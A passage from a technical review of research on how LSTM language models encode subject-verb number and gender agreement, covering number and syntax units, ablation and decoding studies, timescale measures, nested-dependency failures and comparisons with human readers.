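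They present this as a guess, and none of their seven sentence patterns contains a compound that could test it. Compounds may not require a delay, because the gates at each word depend on that word as well as on the previous hidden states. The network could open the input gate at "keys" and close it at "near", since it has already read "near" when it sets the gate there. In Italian, which usually links two nouns with a preposition rather than placing them side by side, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues report that the input gate resets to zero after the subject. That fits the guess, but one difference between two languages is weak evidence.

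A direct test would compare "the car keys", "the car key" and "the car near the tree" word by word. If the guess is right, unit 776 should store a plural at "keys", and unit 988 should clear the singular it stored at "car". The test should also include first nouns that seldom begin a compound. If the gate stays equally open after those, it probably stays open for some other reason.

### What the sign and height mean

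Both units use negative values for the number they store, but the sign has no significance. Suppose we reverse the sign of every weight and constant that goes into an LSTM unit's candidate, and of every weight that leads from the unit's output. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the candidate, C and h all change sign. The gates do not change, and the rest of the network receives the same input, so the network's predictions stay the same while the unit's curve is flipped upside down. Training can produce either version. In an Italian model, the main number unit is positive for plural and negative for singular.

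The meaning of the sign therefore comes from the output weights, through the unit's contribution of (w_greets − w_greet) × h to the log odds of "greets" over "greet". Here are four invented cases:

| h before the verb | Weight to "greets" | Weight to "greet" | Added to the log odds of "greets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.63 | −2 | 1 | 1.89 |
| −0.63 | 2 | −1 | −1.89 |
| −0.63 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −6 | 3 | 1.89 |

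The curve is the same in the first two cases, but the unit multiplies the odds of the singular verb by 6.6 in the first and divides them by 6.6 in the second. In the third, the unit has no direct effect on the choice. In the fourth, the curve is one third as high, but the unit has as much effect as in the first. The height of a curve can show how cleanly a unit separates two conditions, but without the weights it doesn't show how much the unit affects the choice of verb, or in which direction.

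Unit 988 is negative after a singular subject, and its weights favour singular verb forms when its output is negative. Unit 776 shows the same pattern for plurals. This agreement between the curves and the weights is good evidence that the stored values encode number, because the weights come from the trained model and don't depend on the choice of test sentences.

The sum over units also includes constants, which can favour one verb form regardless of the subject. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined this in the same English model, using the same sentences. Their method splits every cell state and hidden state into one part that comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and another that comes from everything else. Tracking both parts through the gates to the output shows which verb form the model would prefer if only the chosen part counted.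 The table gives percentage accuracy on NounPP.

| What counts towards the prediction | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.2 | 87.2 | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| Only the subject's contribution | 93.0 | 90.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Only contributions from the constants in the gates and candidates | 99.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| The subject's contribution without its interactions with those constants | 72.7 | 60.5 | 100 | 99.8 |

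The constants alone almost always produce a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to the singular and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for one. Frequency in the training text does not explain this default, because the plural verb forms in the test occurred there more than five times as often as the singular ones. The output layer's constants favour plural verbs, but the singular default comes from the LSTM layers.

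A negative value in a singular unit may thus come partly from constants rather than from the word "boy". A single curve looks the same either way, so only the gap between the "boy" and "boys" curves isolates the noun's effect. Jumelet and colleagues analysed the whole model and did not measure each unit's share of the default, so how much of the default passes through unit 988 is still unknown.

### Unit 1150 and an open subject-verb dependency

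The gates of the number units must open and close at the right words. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues suspected that other units track sentence structure and control those gates. They looked for these controlling units among the few with the largest weights in the regression on syntactic depth.

Silencing the whole group affected performance on NounPP. It also hurt performance more than silencing random groups of the same size did, both on the corpus set (p = 0.024) and on NounPPAdv with an attractor (p = 0.011 for SP and 0.034 for PS). They then plotted the units one by one. Most had no easily interpretable pattern, but unit 1150 did, and it also had one of the largest weights in the regression.

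The cell value of unit 1150 rises from the subject to the verb and drops abruptly right after the verb, both in "the boy most probably greets the guy" and in "the boy near the car greets the guy". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues also made sentences in which a relative clause puts another verb between the subject and its own verb, as in "the boy that watches the dog greets the guy". The value stays up through the inner verb and drops only after the main one, even when two nouns and two verbs come between the subject and the main verb.

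A regression on depth found this unit, but its curve does not look like a measure of depth. The curve and depth still tend to rise and fall together. In the earlier example about the ten ecstatic cousins, depth climbs to 6 before the verb and falls to 2 at "are". A unit that only tracked whether a subject still lacked its verb would also be high before "are" and low afterwards, so the regression could give it a large weight. Regression can find such a unit, but the evidence for what it tracks comes from its curves across different sentence structures.

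More evidence comes from its connections. For each number unit, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues collected the weights from the other units to the input gate and to the forget gate, and multiplied each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity. They then expressed unit 1150's values as z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the average:

| From unit 1150 to | Unit 776 | Unit 988 |
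|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

These were the most extreme weights into all four gates. The upper layer has 650 units, so a unit picked at random would have about a 1 in 650 chance of having the most extreme weight into even one gate. The signs of the weights also fit, because unit 1150 is positive between the subject and its verb, which pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0 and so preserves the stored number. At the end of the dependency it turns negative, which pushes the gates the other way and prepares the cells for a new number. Unit 1150's output weights do not separate singular from plural verbs, as expected of a unit that controls the timing but does not store the number.

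Suppose that its weight to a number unit's forget gate is 8, its weight to the input gate is −8, and everything else in both sums cancels out. With an output of 0.5, the sums are 4 and −4, and the sigmoid function turns them into gate values:

| Unit 1150's output at the previous word | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The middle row suggests another explanation for why the input gate stays partly open. The gates at "near" depend on unit 1150's output at "boy", when its activity has only begun to rise. The signal to close the input gate may still be weak at "boy" and reach full strength one or two words later. The delay would then be a side effect of the slow rise, and compounds would not be needed to explain it. But a weak signal should also leave the forget gate too low at "near", and Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues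 report no such dip, so other inputs would have to keep that gate open. One can check this by multiplying unit 1150's hidden state at "boy" by its weight to each gate and comparing the result with the rest of the sum.

The two number units also affect each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, with z-scores above 3 from unit 776 to unit 988. Because both units store their number as a negative value, a positive weight closes the other unit's gates. When unit 776 holds a plural, unit 988 is less able to take in a singular or keep an old one. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues describe this as mutual inhibition, which would help prevent both numbers from being active together.

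Large weights show that unit 1150 can control the gates, but they don't show that the model depends on it alone. If it were the only source of the signal to keep the number, silencing it should have done as much damage as silencing unit 776 or 988, and the ablation scan showed no such effect. Other units may send a similar signal, or the gates may stay in roughly the right position without it. A stronger test would be to force unit 1150 to a negative value at "the", just before the attractor. If it controls the gates, unit 988 should then lose the singular number at "cars".

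### Structure or surface rule

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the model uses "genuinely syntactic processing mechanisms", at least to some extent, and that surface heuristics cannot fully explain its agreement. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, agree and describe the circuit as "a genuine syntax-based rule". The claim is convincing for sentences with one long dependency at a time, because several simpler rules do not produce the observed curves.

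Units 776 and 988 keep the stored number at the attractor, so they do not simply copy the number of the latest noun. A rule that held the number for a fixed count of words would not fit dependencies of such different lengths. Unit 1150 stays high through the verb inside a relative clause, so it does not hold the number only until the next verb.

The seven original patterns are not enough to rule out that the unit simply stores the number of the first noun. Linzen and Baroni cite earlier evidence that LSTMs give too much weight to the first noun even when it is not the subject. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues later tested an Italian model on sentences like "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows". After "says", the main number unit returned to about zero. It then stored the number of "friend" and kept it past "boy" until "knows", even when "son" and "friend" differed in number.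 A unit that stored only the first noun's number could not do this. The English model needs the same test, and sentences 5 to 8 of the starting set have the right form for it.

The model also uses surface cues. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) tested the same English model on sentences such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs". Capitalising the first "the", which leaves the structure unchanged, raised accuracy on this type from 65% to 84%. Hao suggests that the capital helps the model identify the subject, since "The" occurs almost only at the start of a sentence.

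Hao then calculated each earlier word's share of the score difference between the right and wrong verb forms. In most sentence types, the subject had a larger share than the other noun when the model was right, and the shares were closer when it was wrong. Accuracy was higher for sentence types where the subject more often had the largest share of any word (correlation 0.65), which supports the view that the model matches verbs with subjects. In sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", however, the other noun had the larger share even when the model was right. Accuracy on these sentences was 69%, or 57% without "that". Hao attributes the small margin above chance to a shortcut, and cautions that the results are not evidence of a general mechanism for nested structure.

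The circuit's size helps explain the trouble with nesting. It has one cell for a singular subject, one for a plural subject and one main unit for timing, so it can track only one long dependency at a time. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number of "boy" occupies the number units until "knows", so the model cannot reliably store the number of "farmer" past "fathers". On sentences of this form, the Italian model did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, because it usually made that verb agree with the outer subject.

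Word choice can affect the model's error rate even when the sentence structure stays the same. Lakretz, Dehaene and King found that the English model's error rate was 22% higher on sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on "The boy that she likes is smiling", although a purely structural procedure would treat the two alike.

More training on nested sentences did not produce a general rule either. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six kinds of recurrent network on invented languages, controlling nesting depth and the number of filler words separately. All six handled longer dependencies than they had seen in training, but none systematically handled deeper nesting, not even those with a built-in stack, a memory designed for nested structures. In sentences with several subjects, the LSTMs did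 best on the innermost and outermost verbs and poorly on those in the middle.

One LSTM unit in that study held the numbers of several nouns at once, which makes its curve much harder to read than that of unit 776 or 988. The unit used large differences in its value for the latest noun and much smaller ones for earlier nouns. As an invented example, let the latest noun add 0.8 if plural and −0.8 if singular, and the noun before it 0.2 or −0.2:

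| Earlier noun | Latest noun | C |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | −1.0 |
| Plural | Singular | −0.6 |
| Singular | Plural | 0.6 |
| Plural | Plural | 1.0 |

On a plot, this looks like a unit that follows the latest noun, with some noise. The earlier noun's number is still encoded as a gap of 0.4 within each pair of lines, but the gap is visible only when every combination of nouns has its own line. Because the gap is small, a little noise can erase it, so this code also has a limit on depth. These limits apply to these recurrent networks, not to language models in general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a large language model, after a few example sentences, did better than people on almost all nested agreement structures tested.

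## Telling persistent units from transient ones

At the word "boys", a persistent unit and a transient unit look the same because both separate plural subjects from singular ones. Both can also have output weights that favour the matching verb form. They differ only later in the sentence, when the persistent unit still holds the subject's number and the transient unit has switched to the number of the latest noun. The upper layer of the 1,300-unit English model contains two known persistent number units and ten known transient ones, so a shortlist based on values at the subject would be mostly transient units.

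### Four units from a 50-unit network

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues plotted both persistent and transient units in their 50-unit network for predicting the number of the next verb. The training data consisted of about 121,500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, each labeled with the verb's number. Because an opening could end after almost any word, the network had to produce a usable prediction at every word. Its error rate on new sentences was 0.83%. The network was trained only to predict number, so clear number units are less surprising here than in a model that predicts words.

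On the 80 short test openings, the network was right in all 40 of the type "the toys of the boy" and made three errors in the 40 of the type "the toys that the boy". Linzen and colleagues then tried one longer pair:

- "the houses of the man from the office across the street", where the next verb is plural
- "the houses that the man from the office across the street", where the next verb is singular

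The network was right with "of" and wrong with "that". Four of its units had curves that are easy to interpret:

| Unit | What its curve follows |
|---|---|
| 46 | The number of the main subject, "houses", from beginning to end |
| 27 | The number of the latest noun, with a reset at the edge of each noun phrase |
| 1 | The number of the noun that the next verb agrees with, as long as the clause is short |
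| 0 | Whether the current word is inside an embedded clause |

Unit 46 is persistent, Unit 27 is transient, and Unit 0 is a syntax unit. Unit 1 is harder to classify. In the short openings, it drops the number of "toys" at "that". In the long opening, it starts the same way, but the effect of "that" fades as more words follow. The network's prediction also correctly becomes singular at "man", then drifts back to plural. Unit 0 still marks the clause as embedded at that point, so the network still represents some of the structure.

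The latest noun cannot explain this error. "Man", "office" and "street" are all singular, so a unit that followed the latest noun would have favoured the right answer. Only "houses" is plural, and Unit 46 had stored that plural throughout. Storing it is useful because the main verb in "the houses that the man sees are" agrees with "houses". But the next verb should be singular, and with the signal from Unit 1 fading, the stored plural probably led the network to predict the wrong form.

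After "that" in the long pair, "man" has the same number as the most recent noun, so the curves can't distinguish a unit that holds the number of "man" from one that follows the most recent noun. Changing "street" to "streets" would separate them.

Unit 1's reset at "that" fits the network's errors on Wikipedia sentences with a single attractor. The network was wrong on 3.2% of these sentences when they had no relative clause and on 9.9% when they had one introduced by a word such as "that". The error rate rose to 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

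### The attractor test

The quickest check on a candidate is to plot the SP and PS conditions and look at the curves after the second noun. If they stay grouped by subject, the unit is persistent. If they cross, it is transient. A ratio makes the result comparable between units. Let D be a unit's average value in PS minus its average value in SP:

R = (D at the last word before the verb) / (D at the subject)

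Four made-up units show the possible outcomes:

| Unit | D at the subject | D before the verb | R | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.94 | holds the subject's number |
| B | 1.6 | −1.5 | −0.94 | has switched to the second noun |
| C | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | holds almost no number |
| D | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.38 | unclear |

Unit D might be leaky, or it might respond to both nouns. The PP and SS conditions can distinguish these possibilities. If the unit leaks, PP minus SS is about 0.6 before the verb, the same as PS minus SP. If it responds to both nouns, their effects add up when the nouns match in number and partly cancel when they differ. For example, a subject effect of 1.0 and a second-noun effect of 0.4 would give 1.4 for PP minus SS and 0.6 for PS minus SP.

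Whether a unit appears persistent depends on the test sentences. Unit 1 in the 50-unit network would pass a test on "the toys of the boy", since its weakness appeared only in a longer clause. The test should therefore include sentences with two attractors and sentences with an adverb after the attractor, which show whether the unit still holds the number after the attractor. It should also include sentences 5 to 8 of the starting set, to catch a unit that stores the first noun's number.

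### Decoding across time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues applied a more formal version of this test to the English model. They trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from cell values at the subject, then applied it without retraining to all the other words in the sentence. They used only the SP and PS conditions of NounPP. They scored the classifier by AUC, which here is the share of singular-plural pairs it ranked in the right order.

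They did this separately for unit 776, for unit 988, and for all the other units together. With either number unit alone, the AUC stayed high throughout. With all the other units, it was fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about zero at the second noun.

An AUC of zero does not mean that the units have lost the information about number. A classifier with nothing to go on puts about half the pairs in the right order and scores 0.5. To score zero, it must get every pair wrong, which takes as much information as getting every pair right. In SP and PS sentences the second noun always has the opposite number to the subject. At "cars" in "the boy near the cars", a transient unit therefore takes the value that meant "plural subject" when the classifier was learning, and the order of every pair is reversed. The choice of conditions matters a great deal:

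| Unit, after the second noun | AUC on SP and PS | AUC on SS and PP | AUC on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the subject's number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the latest noun | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Holds no number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A unit that follows the latest noun scores the same as one that holds no number when all four conditions are combined, but their scores differ as much as possible when only SP and PS are used.

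Retraining the classifier at each word would make every transient unit look persistent, because a classifier trained at "cars" on SP and PS sentences would learn the reversed rule and score 1. A single unit does not need a classifier, since a linear classifier with one input can choose only a direction and a threshold, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. One can instead check whether the unit's value is higher or lower for plural at the subject, keep that direction, and compute the AUC of the raw values at each later word.

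An AUC between 0 and 0.5 may mean that a pattern has only partly reversed. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* reports such a case in brain recordings. A classifier trained on the activity 114 milliseconds after a sound had an AUC of 0.71 at that moment and 0.34 at 200 milliseconds. If the pattern had simply changed sign, 1 minus the later score would have roughly equalled the earlier one. The peak scores differed significantly on this comparison, so the researchers concluded that the reversal was only partial. Similarly, an LSTM unit with an AUC of 0.95 at the subject and 0.30 after the attractor has not fully switched, because 1 − 0.30 is only 0.70. The unit may respond to both nouns.

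The ten transient units in the English model switch completely. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found that each unit's AUC was above 0.9 at the subject and fell to zero once the attractor appeared. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues add that verbs can also make such units switch, since they carry number too.

The transient units may be responsible for many of the model's agreement errors. Units 776 and 988 nearly always hold the right number, even when the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues suspect interference from the transient units, though they did not test this. In an invented example, a persistent unit adds 3 to the log odds of the right verb, and each of ten transient units subtracts 0.35 after an attractor. The total is −0.5, so the model chooses the wrong verb even though the persistent unit holds the right number. When the second noun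 matches the subject, the transient units add 3.5 instead, for a total of 6.5. Blocking the second noun's main route raised accuracy from 87% to 93%, which fits this explanation. Computing each unit's contribution from its output weights and hidden state, separately for sentences the model gets right and wrong, would test it directly.

### Two codes for the same number

Giulianelli and colleagues applied decoding across time to whole layers of the same model. They trained a separate classifier on the upper layer's cell states at each word position from the subject to the verb, then tested every classifier at every position. The sentences came from a corpus and had an attractor three words after the subject and two more words before the verb.

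When the model predicted the right verb, classifiers trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well at each other's positions, despite the attractor. The one trained on the word just after the attractor transferred best, while those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the model represents number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a "deep" code for the words that follow.

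This seems to contradict the results for units 776 and 988, where a classifier trained at the subject worked all the way to the verb. The results probably differ because the classifiers received different inputs. A classifier that receives all 650 values at the subject can rely on any unit that separates singular from plural there, including transient units and units that respond to particular nouns. Those units mislead it a few words later. After the attractor, only units that still hold the subject's number are reliable. A decoder meant to find persistent units should therefore be trained on words after the attractor in all four conditions, so that it can't succeed by predicting the opposite of the attractor's number.

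Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the classifiers found. Just after the subject, they paused the model and slightly changed the cell and hidden states in both layers to move the classifiers' output towards the correct number. They then ran the model on the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the English test set of Gulordava and colleagues, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense version. For instance, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the change "suggests" was clearly more probable.

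The researchers supplied the right answer for each sentence, so the method can't improve a model in normal use. But it shows that a small change at the subject can last until the verb and alter the model's prediction. It also confirms that some errors begin at the subject, before any attractor.

### From the forget gate to a timescale

The attractor test shows whether a unit keeps the subject's number over a given stretch of words. A timescale is meant to describe how long a unit can keep a value in general. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive one from the forget gate, following an argument by Tallec and Ollivier (2018) in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*

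Suppose that nothing new enters a cell and its forget gate stays at f. Each word multiplies the stored value by f, so after n words

C_n = f^n × C_0 = e^(n × ln f) × C_0

The timescale T is the number of words after which the value has fallen to 1/e of its starting value, or about 37%. This happens when T × ln f = −1, which gives

T = −1 / ln f

For f = 0.98, ln f is −0.0202 and T is 49.5 words. Other values show how sensitive T is when the gate is close to 1:

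| Forget gate f | T in words | Left after 5 words | Left after 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.98 | 49.5 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 3% | under 0.001% |

The derivation assumes that the network receives no input after the starting point, and it ignores the influence of other units on the gate. In real text the gate changes at every word, so Mahto and colleagues average a unit's forget gate over many test sequences and put the average into the formula. In an LSTM trained on newspaper text, more than 90% of the estimated timescales were shorter than ten words, and the longest were around 150 words.

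The average forget gate value can be very misleading for a number unit. For example, a hypothetical number unit might have its forget gate at 0.05 for two words in ten, which clears the cell, and at 0.98 for the other eight. The average is 0.794, which gives a timescale T of 4.3 words. A cell with its gate always at 0.794 would have the same timescale and would keep 16% of its value over eight words, but the number unit would keep 85% over its eight words at 0.98 if they came in a row.

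The average is also poor at separating persistent units from transient ones. A persistent unit clears its cell at each new subject, and a transient unit clears it at each new noun. In "the boy near the cars greets", their gates may differ only at "cars".

A better measure is the product of the actual gate values from the subject to the verb, which gives the share of the stored value that survives. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* multiplies decay values along real text in this way for a 2026 recurrent model with 15 memory components of identical design. Stored information fell to 1/e within one to three tokens (words or pieces of words) in six of the components, and within 5 to 322 tokens in the other nine. The paper notes that only an ablation could show whether the model uses the slower components for long-range prediction. Similarly, an LSTM unit with a forget gate near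 1 can keep a value for a long time but may hold nothing useful.

### Swapping the context

One can also measure how long earlier text affects a unit without looking at its gates. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted a method from brain research for this:

1. Take a long sentence with ", and" in the middle and run the model on it.
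2. Replace everything before the cut with a passage from elsewhere in the same book, and run the model again.
3. At each word after the cut, compute the absolute difference between a unit's values in the two runs.
4. Average over many sentences and replacements, fit a smooth curve, and note how many words it takes for the difference to fall by half.

Both runs receive the same words after the cut, so any remaining difference must come from the earlier text. Chien and colleagues tested the English model that contains units 776, 988 and 1150, using 77 sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, with 30 replacement passages. They obtained timescales for 635 of the 650 upper-layer units. About 70% were below three words, and about 13% were above seven.

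The abstract reports that the method "assigned long timescales" to units already known to track long-range syntactic dependencies, but the figures in the paper are less favourable. The syntax unit, 1150, had a timescale of about seven words and ranked 64th of 635. The two number units had timescales of about three words and ranked around 129th, which the paper calls medium. Both are still in roughly the top fifth, but a cutoff of seven words would have excluded them. Timescales measured on Wikipedia sentences correlated closely with those from the novel (r = 0.82), so the choice of text does not explain the number units' short timescales.

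Three words is a surprisingly short span for units that hold the subject's number across an attractor and, in some sentences, across a whole relative clause. A number unit probably holds a value only until the subject's verb appears. In "the girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it", the first subject gets its verb long before the cut. The next subject, "boy", is the second word after "and". At that word, the number units clear their cells and store the number of "boy" in both runs, so the difference between the runs disappears.

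In this invented example, both units start with a difference of 1 at the cut, and the leaky unit's forget gate is always at 0.90:

| Word after the cut | Leaky unit | Number unit |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| boy | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| near | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| cars | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The number unit's difference falls below half at the second word, while the leaky unit's stays above half until the seventh. Even so, the number unit may store the singular number of "boy" almost unchanged until the verb.

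When Chien and colleagues cut the text at a full stop instead of a comma, most units had timescales near zero. If stored values faded at a fixed rate, the punctuation would make no difference, so most units seem to clear old content at particular points in the text. This supports the explanation above, but only for the units in general.

They also cut sentences after the 15th token, where a subject is more likely to have appeared without its verb. If the explanation is right, the number units should have longer timescales there. The timescales from the two cuts correlated closely (r = 0.83), though a few units had longer or shorter timescales at the later cut. But a correlation across hundreds of units, most with very short timescales, is weak evidence about two particular units. An arbitrary cut will also often fall where no long dependency is open.

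The NounPP curves are a more direct test. "The boy near the car" and "the boys near the car" differ by one word, so comparing them amounts to a context swap within an open dependency. The activations of units 776 and 988 continue to differ through the shared words that follow, up to the verb, so their timescale measured this way is at least as long as the dependency.

This explanation fits the syntax unit less well. The unit's value also drops after the verb, so the same reasoning predicts a short timescale rather than seven words. Perhaps its value after ", and" depends on whether the earlier text left some larger structure open, as in "she said that the girl kicked the ball, and". Its gradual rise could also delay when the two runs agree. The explanation is therefore convincing for the number units but does not fully account for all units that follow sentence structure.

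A search for long timescales would also find many units unrelated to agreement. Chien and colleagues note that almost all the long-timescale units they found have no known function. Mahto and colleagues fixed the timescales of two of a model's three layers before training, then silenced the second layer's units in groups. Silencing the units with timescales of about 20 to 300 words did the most harm to predictions of rare words, which probably depend more on a passage's topic than on its grammar. Average timescale is therefore a poor filter for number units. Context swapping is more useful if the cut falls between a subject and its verb and the two contexts differ in the subject's number.

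### Two dependencies at once

Because so few units are persistent, a network should fail when it has to track two long dependencies at once. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the persistent units store the number of "son", and the transient units switch from the number of "girl" to that of "fathers" just before "loves", so the network should get the number of "loves" wrong.

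Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction on the Italian model with four types of sentence, given here in English:

| | Short inner dependency | Long inner dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | the son says that the boy loves | the son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | the son that the boy observes avoids | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

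The successive sentences are controls. Up to the inner verb, they differ in structure from the nested ones only by the word "says", which completes the first dependency before the second begins. The researchers generated 4,096 sentences of each type, varying whether each noun was singular or plural.

The next table shows what each of the two kinds of number unit would contribute at the inner verb of a nested sentence. "Right" means that the number a unit holds matches the inner subject.

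| Inner dependency | Outer subject | Inner subject | Attractor | Persistent units | Transient units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | singular | plural | none | wrong | right |
| Long | singular | singular | plural | right | wrong |
| Long | singular | plural | plural | wrong | right |
| Long | plural | singular | plural | wrong | wrong |

The model made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences it was better than chance at the outer verb, whatever the length of the inner dependency. When the two subjects differed in number, it made many errors at the inner verb of short nested sentences but still did clearly better than chance, while on long nested sentences it did worse than chance at that verb.

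The curves support the explanation. The model's most important number unit keeps the outer subject's number past the inner subject and the inner verb. The second most important unit also holds the outer subject's number, though less steadily, and the third doesn't hold number for that long, so none of the three is available to track the inner subject's number. The below-chance score also supports the explanation. A model that merely lacked the number of "girl" would choose the right verb about half the time, so something must be pushing this model towards the wrong form.

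A stricter test would silence the persistent units only at the last word before the inner verb. In the third row of the table, the transient units hold the right number, so silencing the persistent units there should make the model choose the right verb much more often.

The errors alone are weaker evidence, because Transformers made similar ones. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) tested four Transformers. All were nearly perfect when the inner dependency was short, but adding three words to it brought them below chance. Transformers have no memory cells to occupy, so a shortage of persistent units is not the only possible cause of this failure.

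Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues also ran the experiment with 61 Italian psychology students. Each student read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, and missing one of these counted as an error.

| | Italian model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Successive sentences | almost no errors | few errors |
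| Differing subjects do more harm at the inner verb than at the outer verb | yes | yes |
| Differing subjects do more harm when the inner dependency is long | yes | no significant difference |
| Inner verb of long nested sentences, differing subjects | worse than chance | slightly better than chance (p = 0.028) |

Like the model, people thus had more trouble with the inner verb, even though the outer verb is always further from its subject. But three extra words did not make their performance collapse as the model's did. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with the model able to track one long dependency and people able to track two but not three.

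That is possible, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The model had to predict the verb, while people judged it after reading it. The human error rate also counts only sentences that contained a mistake, so a participant who was cautious about reporting mistakes would miss more than half of them without being confused about number. Chance level is therefore less clear for people than for the model.

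The students also had 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions and were told after every sentence whether they had answered correctly. The model had no such practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites a finding by Lampinen that even after training, people seem to perform near chance the first few times they see a difficult structure of this kind. Some of the human advantage over the model may therefore come from practice during the experiment.

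## Gender units, other languages and other architectures

Units 776, 988 and 1150 come from one training run on English text. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same text could produce a different mechanism, perhaps with number spread over hundreds of units. Researchers need more runs to rule this out, and tests on other languages and features to find out whether the mechanism is specific to English number.

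### Twenty Italian models

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues started with the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units, like the English one. They trained 19 more models on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, changing only the random starting weights. They then ran a top-k ablation on each of the 20 models, silencing together up to ten of the units whose removal hurt performance most.

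With a plural subject and a singular attractor (PS), every model fell to chance before four units were silenced, and the average reached chance at two, about 0.15% of the 1,300 units. A result that recurs in 20 runs is very unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. It is weaker evidence about LSTMs of other sizes or with other training settings, because every run used the same size and settings.

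In 19 of the 20 models, the gate and cell curves also look much like those of units 776 and 988. In the original Italian model, ablating unit 815 harmed performance most. Its cell state is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one, and its output weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into two separate groups.

The second-ranked unit in that model stores only plurals, and less reliably, because the article before the attractor disturbs its hidden state. Italian articles can do this because they have singular and plural forms, unlike English "the". When the researchers multiplied the output weights by each unit's average activity, only the top four units clearly favoured one verb form. They had ranked these units by damage in the PS condition, so the list may leave out units that matter mainly for singular subjects.

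They also found ten transient number units, the same count as in the English model. They lacked suitable resources to look for syntax units in Italian, but reasoned that such units must exist because the model handles long-distance agreement correctly. This inference is plausible but untested. The signal to open and close the gates could instead come from many units together, in which case no single unit's curve would resemble that of unit 1150.

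### One-sided and two-sided units

Unit 815 tracks both singular and plural subjects, while the English model uses a separate unit for each. The English units have one-sided coding because unit 988 moves away from zero only after singular subjects and unit 776 only after plural ones. Unit 815 has two-sided coding, with opposite signs for the two numbers. Of the 19 Italian models with the usual dynamics, 7 use two-sided units and 12 use one-sided units. All 19 learned from the same text, so the random starting weights must determine which type of coding develops.

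Whether a unit is two-sided or one-sided may make little difference to the rest of the network. Suppose a unit's output weight is larger by 5 for "greets" than for "greet". A two-sided unit with h = 0.4 after singular subjects and −0.4 after plural ones adds 2 or −2 to the log odds of the singular verb. A one-sided unit with h = 0 and −0.8 adds 0 or −4. If constants elsewhere in the model with the one-sided unit add 2, the two models make exactly the same predictions.

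The two models differ only when someone silences the unit. The table gives the total log odds of the singular verb in three invented models, so a positive number means the model predicts "greets".

| Model | Constant | Singular subject | Plural subject | Either subject, unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided unit, no default | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Two-sided unit, singular default | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
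| One-sided plural unit, singular default | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the first model, silencing the unit reduces accuracy to chance for both singular and plural subjects. The other two models still get every sentence with a singular subject right, but get every one with a plural subject wrong. A model with a one-sided plural unit therefore needs either a default in the constants or a partner such as unit 988 to favour the singular when the plural unit is at zero. As the second row shows, a model with a two-sided unit can also have a default, so the shape of a unit's curve is not enough to tell whether the model has a default.

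### Gender units in Italian and French

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the ablations on the 20 Italian models with sentences in which an adjective must match the subject's gender. Silencing one unit sharply reduced accuracy. Silencing three reduced it to an average of 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor (MF) and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine one (FM). The top gender unit in the original model keeps the subject's gender past the attractor, and its output weights separate masculine from feminine adjectives. Gender is thus concentrated in about as few units as number, although it belongs to the noun itself and affects different words.

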